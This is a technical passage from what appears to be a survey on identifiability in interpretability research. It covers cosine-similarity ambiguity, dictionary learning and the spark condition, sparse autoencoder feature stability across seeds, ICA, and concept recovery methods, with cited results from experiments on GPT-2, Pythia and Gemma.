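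*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows how much the form of the penalty can matter. It studies recommender systems that represent users and items, such as films, as vectors and predict a user's interest in an item from the inner product of their vectors. People often measure the similarity of two items by the cosine between their vectors.

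Suppose two items have the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.8. If we divide the first coordinate of every item vector by 3 and multiply the first coordinate of every user vector by 3, all predictions stay the same. But the two item vectors become (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their cosine similarity falls to 0. If we use 9 instead of 3, it falls to −0.8.

Steck and colleagues compare two penalties. The first applies to the matrix of products between the two sets of learned vectors. This rescaling does not change that matrix, so the cosines stay arbitrary. In one extreme case, with as many dimensions as items, a permitted rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero. The second penalises the user and item vectors separately, as in the derivation above, and leaves only rotations and reflections, so the cosines are unique.

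Steck and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data on 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters. Under the first penalty, three reasonable rescalings of the same trained model gave very different similarities between items. They also cite evidence that the first penalty predicts held-out data better, so choosing the more accurate model would give less meaningful cosines. They leave open whether the unique cosines from the second penalty are the best measure of similarity.

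*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the training objective is at fault. If the vectors must have length 1 during training, individual coordinates can no longer be rescaled, and the ambiguity that Steck and colleagues describe disappears. As with normalisation layers, this holds only if the vectors are varied enough. If every item vector is (±0.71, ±0.71), one can stretch the first coordinate and shrink the second so that all the items keep length 1 while the angles between them change. The user vectors would also have to keep length 1 under the opposite rescaling, which a varied set of users would rule out.

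## From a linear map to individual features

Researchers who interpret a model usually want single features, such as a direction that tracks only whether a text is French. Linear identifiability does not determine these features. Suppose the next token depends on two latent variables, z₁ for how French the text is and z₂ for how likely the next noun is to be plural, and a perfect model has the embedding (z₁, z₂). As with the three-token model, a second model with the embedding (z₁ + z₂, z₂), or any other invertible linear mixture, can make the same predictions. The second model's first coordinate rises both when the text is more French and when the next noun is more likely to be plural. To prefer one model's coordinates, we need an assumption beyond the predictions.

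The most common assumption is sparsity. Suppose that at most one of the two latent variables is nonzero in any text. In the first model, all the embeddings lie on the two coordinate axes. In the second, they lie on the lines spanned by (1, 0) and (1, 1). Either way, a plot of the embeddings shows two lines, one along each latent variable's direction. If z₁ and z₂ were independent normal variables instead, the plot would show an elliptical cloud in both models, with nothing to mark the two directions.

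### Dictionary learning and the spark condition

Dictionary learning extends this idea to many latent variables. It assumes that each activation h equals D z, where D and z are both unknown. The columns of D are fixed directions, and the code z is k-sparse, meaning at most k of its entries are nonzero. D can have more columns than rows, so there can be more features than dimensions.

Even when D is known, an activation may have several sparse codes. In the earlier example, three latent variables have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If only one can be active at a time, the activation (2, 2) must mean z₃ = 2. If two can be active, it could also mean z₁ = z₂ = 2.

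The spark of D is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent, which is 3 in this example. Two k-sparse codes differ in at most 2k entries, so they can produce the same activation only if some set of 2k or fewer columns is dependent. Every k-sparse code is therefore unique if and only if the spark is greater than 2k.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that D is then unique too, up to the order and scale of its columns, if the data contain enough combinations of active features. For k = 1, each activation is a multiple of one column of D, so any other dictionary that reproduces the data with 1-sparse codes must have a column parallel to that column. Two columns of D can't share a counterpart, because they would then be parallel and the spark would be 2. The columns of the two dictionaries therefore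 match one to one. For larger k, the proof matches the subspaces spanned by sets of k columns, then shows that this matching must come from a matching of single columns.

If the codes are drawn at random, k + 1 examples of every possible set of k active features are enough for the theorem to hold. For 16,384 features with 64 active at a time, that is more than 10¹⁸² examples. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but no real training set meets the stated condition.

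### The code survives a change of basis

If h = D z in one model and a linearly equivalent model has h′ = A h, then

h′ = (A D) z.

The two models share the same code z but have different dictionaries. Both dictionaries have the same spark, because an invertible matrix cannot create or remove linear dependence. In the ideal case, dictionary learning therefore finds the same features in both models, active in the same texts and with the same relative strengths, though their directions differ.

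Hillar and Sommer illustrate this with patches of photographs, which they compress to half as many dimensions with a random matrix. The dictionary learned from the compressed patches looks like noise. But correlating its codes with the original patches recovers the striped patterns that dictionary learning finds in uncompressed photographs.

Theorem 4.4 of Zhou and Klindt applies the same idea to classifiers with more latent variables than dimensions. They assume that the latent vector z is k-sparse and affects the labels only through a smaller set of combinations, A\*z, where A\* has spark greater than 2k. If the embedding has enough dimensions for these combinations, the part of it that affects predictions is Az for some matrix A. Any change in z that preserves Az must also preserve the log-odds, and therefore A\*z. The two matrices have equal rank, so the converse also holds. A therefore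 has the same spark as A\*, and each embedding has only one k-sparse code.

This gives individual latent variables instead of mixtures, but only if A is known. Finding A from the embeddings alone is the dictionary learning problem, and solving it also requires enough different combinations of active features.

In their experiment, they compressed 16 latent variables into eight dimensions and trained a linear encoder to predict 64 labels, with one, two or three latent variables active at a time. Supervised sparse regression recovered the latent variables almost perfectly in all three cases, while an ordinary linear map explained only about half of their variance. Unsupervised dictionary learning did less well than sparse regression. Its mean correlation coefficient was about 0.86 with one active latent variable and notably lower with two or three.

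The score of 0.86 is only slightly above the 0.85 scored by the three-token model and its mixed twin, so it is less impressive than it seems. A random matrix of this size satisfies the spark condition in all three cases, so the drop in score must come from the learning algorithm, its penalty or the limited data. The linear encoder received the latent variables directly, so this experiment did not test recovery from nonlinear observations such as images.

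### Why a sparse autoencoder can miss the code

A sparse autoencoder's encoder computes a sparse code from an activation, and its decoder multiplies the code by D. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest entries of the code, while the older ReLU version penalises the sum of the entries. Both are trained to minimise the squared reconstruction error.

A perfect reconstruction would have zero error in every basis, but in practice some error always remains. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that TopK autoencoders trained on GPT-2 with 64 active features explained 89% of the variance. A change of basis turns an error e into A e, which generally has a different length, so the choice of basis can affect which features are worth keeping.

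Suppose an autoencoder can use only one of the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) to reconstruct the activation (3, 2). Keeping the first leaves a squared error of 4 and keeping the second leaves 9, so the first is better. An equivalent model might double the second coordinate, which gives (3, 4). Now keeping the first leaves 16 and keeping the second leaves 9, so the second is better. The two models make the same predictions, but the active feature that minimizes reconstruction error differs between them.

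The lengths of the directions cause a similar problem. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, explain that the standard training recipe gives every column of D length 1, which prevents a feature from having a smaller code and a longer direction. The penalty on a code is then the total length of the pieces that make up the activation. For example, (2, 2) can be written as (2, 0) + (0, 2) or as (3, 1) + (−1, 1). The total length is 4 for the first pair and 4.58 for the second, so the first has the lower penalty. If A divides the first coordinate by ten, the totals become 2.2 and 2.05, and the second has the lower penalty.

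Whitening the activations first would remove this dependence. The whitened activations of two linearly equivalent models differ only by a rotation or reflection, which preserves errors and lengths. However, whitening gives every direction the same weight, including those with almost no variance, which may contain mostly noise.

### Agreement across random seeds

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so we can't compare a sparse autoencoder's features with them. We can instead train the autoencoder twice on the same activations, from different random starting weights, and see whether the features agree. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) described its training runs as robust to the random seed, based on two seeds. Later studies that matched individual features found much less agreement.

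Paulo and Belrose count a feature as shared between two autoencoders if its encoder and decoder vectors both match it to the same feature in the other autoencoder, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two TopK autoencoders with about 32,000 features, trained from different seeds on a middle layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. For autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Across nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical Pythia autoencoder appeared in no other run. Many of these had good explanations, so a single run probably misses some interpretable features. The shared fraction rose with longer training and fell when the autoencoders had more features in total or more active at once.

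Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They matched decoder vectors one to one in TopK autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M and found an average absolute cosine of 0.80. This figure is not comparable with 42%, because poor matches still add to an average. About 83% of pairs had a cosine above 0.58. The autoencoders had half as many features and used a different part of the network, and Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement. The average cosine was 0.51 for the rarest features, active on at most 2.4 tokens per million, and 0.96 for the most common.

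In the largest study, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on a middle layer of GPT-2. They counted how often each feature reappeared in another run with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They also compared several types of autoencoder, including JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

| Type | Active features | Variance explained | Reappear in at most 5% of runs | Reappear in at least 95% of runs |
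|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83% | 0.3% | 81% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 5.3% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 9.8% | 52% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 11.8% | 50% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90% | 3.8% | 60% |

The ReLU autoencoders were the most stable but reconstructed the activations worst. Paulo and Belrose also found them more stable than TopK autoencoders, but Song and colleagues found the opposite. The ranking therefore seems to depend on the details of training. Stability also differs from accuracy, which Song and colleagues measured in a simulation with 16 known features in eight dimensions. TopK autoencoders scored 0.97 for recovering the true directions, and ReLU autoencoders scored 0.63.

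Disagreement between runs doesn't always mean that the features are wrong. When Song and colleagues gave TopK autoencoders 160 features to represent 80 true ones, the score against the true features was 0.95, but the agreement between runs was only 0.77 because the spare features differed from run to run.

The share of unstable features in GPT-2 levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens of training. These features were active less often than the stable ones and tended to track surface details such as word fragments or punctuation. Removing them damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable features did.

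Although the unstable features differed between runs, they spanned similar subspaces. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different runs learn different bases for the same subspace. They tested this in a simulation with 100 features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The spark condition accounts for this, because any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent. The spark is therefore at most 3, which is too low for the condition to hold with the simulation's eight active features at a time.

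The evidence is less clear in GPT-2 than in the simulation. The unstable features had an effective dimension of about 60% of the full space, so their subspaces would overlap considerably by chance. The paper acknowledges that other mechanisms may also produce unstable features.

Agreement between seeds is still a useful check. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable features largely disappeared, even though automatically generated explanations of the features could still score well. However, the check uses cosines, which depend on the basis, so applying the same invertible matrix to both dictionaries can change how many features count as shared.

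### Conditions for unique features

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that TopK autoencoders should find unique features. If reconstruction is perfect and the encoder recovers every k-sparse code from its activation, the spark condition holds and Hillar and Sommer's theorem applies. But training does not achieve perfect reconstruction, and it covers only activations that occur in the data. The version of the theorem they use requires even more examples than the one above.

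*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that computing the spark is NP-hard. It can rarely be checked directly, so researchers use simpler conditions. The paper gives the condition μ(k − 1) < 1, where μ is the mutual coherence, the largest absolute cosine between two columns of D. This condition guarantees only that any k columns are independent. The directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) satisfy it for k = 2, since μ is 0.71, but we have already seen an activation with two codes in those directions. The stronger condition μ(2k − 1) < 1 guarantees uniqueness.

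No large sparse autoencoder could meet this stronger condition. For example, with 64 active features, μ would have to be below 0.008, but any 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions include a pair with an absolute cosine of at least 0.035. The features may still be unique, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, propose a more practical condition. They prove that a stable dictionary is not enough, since for some dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different features. They also show that both the dictionary and the codes are nearly unique if, among other requirements, the features active in any two observed codes are nearly perpendicular as a group. We can measure this in a trained autoencoder because it involves only combinations of features that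 occur in the data. However, angles depend on the basis, so the condition may hold for one model and fail for an equivalent one. It may also fail for related concepts, whose directions often overlap.

Two other papers give guarantees under different assumptions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery only in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost every activation contains at most one feature. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) covers cases with more features than dimensions and an unknown number of features. Its guarantee requires that each activation contain few features and that the data include at least as many activations as features.

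### Independent components

Independence can also single out features. After whitening the data, independent component analysis (ICA) looks for the rotation that makes the coordinates as far from normally distributed as possible. This works because a mixture of independent variables is closer to normal than the variables themselves. For example, if z₁ and z₂ are independent with the same distribution, z₁ + z₂ has half the excess kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) of either variable. With enough data, ICA therefore finds the same components in linearly equivalent models, up to order, sign and scale.

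*Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) applied ICA to 300-dimensional word vectors. Many of the resulting axes had a clear meaning, such as "italian" or "cars", and each word had large values on only a few axes. Principal components gave less distinct patterns.

The main limitation of standard ICA is that it cannot separate more features than the model has dimensions. It also assumes that the factors are independent, as *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA* (2024) notes. We can partly check this assumption by measuring whether the recovered components are independent. If they remain strongly dependent, the assumption is probably false. Many concepts in text depend on one another, such as "is about Paris" and "is in French".

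### Data in which known concepts vary

Researchers can also choose data in which particular concepts vary. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) start from a general dataset and several filtered versions of it. Each filter selects data in which one or more concepts have roughly a chosen value, such as images of dark red objects. They define a concept as a direction a in the latent space, and its value at a point z is a·z.

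If the filters have normally distributed noise, the log-odds that a sample came from a filtered dataset rather than the original are a quadratic function of the concepts' values. Rajendran and colleagues prove that n + 1 filtered datasets and the original are typically enough to recover n concepts, except for their order and the scale and offset of their values. For five concepts, seven datasets would typically be enough, even if the data had 1,000 latent variables. The filters must combine the concepts in varied enough ways. For example, for any two concepts, some filter must use the first but not the second.

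In simulations with two to four concepts and up to eight latent variables, the mean correlation coefficient was between 0.86 and 0.98. Because the paper's experiment on the language model LLaMA assumed that the model already represents truth linearly, it did not test recovery. The experiment used this assumption to design a steering method that raised accuracy on a test of truthfulness from 25.7% to 29.5%.

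We can easily meet the theorem's diversity conditions if we design the filters ourselves, but ensuring that each filter selects only for the intended feature is harder. For example, French texts collected from a different source may also differ in topic and style, and the method would then recover a mixture of language, topic and style.

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, use pairs of texts that differ in only some of their concepts. One of their examples pairs "pretty pink round matte frame" with "ugly grey round metallic frame", where the shape and object stay the same. They assume that the embedding is a linear function of the concepts. Subtracting one embedding from the other then removes every concept that did not change, which leaves

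f(x̃) − f(x) = D δ,

where δ lists the changes in the concepts that can vary.

An ordinary linear autoencoder trained on these differences recovers δ only up to an invertible matrix. Joshi and colleagues point out that this is not enough for steering, because each learned direction may change several concepts. If the autoencoder also has to use as few nonzero entries as possible on average, only the order and scale of the concepts remain unknown, because any other mixture would make the average δ less sparse. The proof requires the varying concepts to have linearly independent directions, so there can be no more of them than dimensions. It also requires that no two concepts always change together.

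They tested the method on the last layer of Gemma-2-2B, mostly against sparse autoencoders. The scores are mean correlation coefficients with the labelled concepts.

| Data | Paired differences | Published sparse autoencoder | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, language changes | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Words, two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
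| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The theory does not require concepts to be independent, so it predicts the large advantage for correlated concepts. The advantage is small on the realistic datasets in the last three rows, and a probe trained with labels does much better on two of them. Better recovery also does not always accompany better steering. When Joshi and colleagues gave the autoencoder more features than concepts, steering improved even though the recovery score fell substantially.

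### Non-negative activations with small energy

The previous section showed that penalizing the size of embeddings and unembeddings leaves only rotations and reflections undetermined. Theorem 4.3 of Zhou and Klindt shows that if activations also cannot be negative, each neuron encodes exactly one latent variable.

The theorem makes strong assumptions about the data. The latent variables z are non-negative, and within each class they are independent and follow exponential distributions whose means depend on the class. The product of these means is the same for every class, and all classes are equally common. The log-odds are then linear in z, so a perfect classifier with as many neurons as latent variables computes A z for an invertible matrix A. Among these classifiers, the theorem selects the one with the smallest energy, defined as the average squared length of the activations. It also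 fixes the total variance within classes, since the model could otherwise shrink all its activations and enlarge its unembeddings.

Because each latent variable can be positive while the others are zero, non-negative activations require every entry of A to be non-negative. A neuron that mixes two latent variables then uses extra energy. Suppose both variables have a mean and variance close to 1 in every class. These three models have the same variance within classes.

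| First neuron | Second neuron | Energy | Always non-negative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | z₂ | 4 | Yes |
| (z₁ + z₂)/√2 | z₂ | 5 | Yes |
| (z₁ + z₂)/√2 | (z₁ − z₂)/√2 | 4 | No |

The energy requirement excludes the second model, and non-negativity excludes the third. In general, the energy is lowest when each row of A has a single positive entry, so only the order and scale of the latent variables remain unknown.

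In simulations with five latent variables and 100 classes, networks with non-negative outputs approached this solution slowly. Within a million training steps, only three of ten runs without weight decay reached a mean correlation coefficient of 0.9, compared with all ten runs with the strongest weight decay. The result held when the latent variables were moderately dependent, but not when some of their values were negative. When Zhou and Klindt flipped the sign of each latent variable with a probability of 0.1, the mean correlation coefficient fell from 0.99 to 0.77.

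We can easily check whether a network's activations are non-negative, but not whether the latent variables are. The theorem also requires exactly one neuron per latent variable, which is unlikely in a language model.

### Axes favoured by the architecture and the optimiser

Many networks apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' axes different from other directions. ReLU, for example, turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first apply the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the input becomes (0, −1) and ReLU outputs (0, 0), from which no later step can recover (1, 0). The only invertible matrices that we can move from one side of a ReLU layer to the other are those that reorder the neurons and rescale them by positive factors.

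A ReLU at the end of the last layer can also narrow the linear ambiguity. Suppose that two such models make the same predictions, satisfy the diversity condition and have, for every neuron, some input that activates it alone. A maps the first model's embeddings of these inputs to embeddings of the second model, which are non-negative, so all entries of A are non-negative. The same argument in the other direction shows that the inverse of A is non-negative too. Such a matrix can only reorder and rescale the coordinates, so the two models have the same neurons, although each neuron may still respond to a mixture of concepts.

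Some evidence suggests that individual neurons correspond across real networks. Zhou and Klindt gave each neuron an automatic interpretability score and measured its highest correlation with any neuron in another network. More interpretable neurons had closer counterparts in all twelve comparisons between four image models. The pattern was weaker in three small language models, and the correlations between the neurons of two macaques were not statistically significant. These results suggest that the axes are not arbitrary, but they don't show that the interpretable neurons encode true latent variables.

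The main vectors that pass between a transformer's blocks do not go through a neuron-wise function, so if their axes are special, the optimiser may be the cause. Plain gradient descent has no preferred axes, because rotating the coordinates rotates each step. Adam rescales each coordinate separately, so its steps depend on the choice of axes. Its first step depends only on the sign of each coordinate of the gradient, so a gradient of (1, 0.1) gives a step along (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates by 45°, take Adam's first step and rotate back, the step is along (1, 0).

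One of Zhou and Klindt's results may be an example of this effect. When they replaced the non-negative output in their simulation with a linear one, the neurons still matched the latent variables with a score of 0.97. Theorem 4.3 does not cover this case. Neither the training loss nor weight decay can explain the match, because both stay the same when we rotate the output and the unembeddings together. Adam is the most likely explanation, but they did not train the same network with plain gradient descent to test this.
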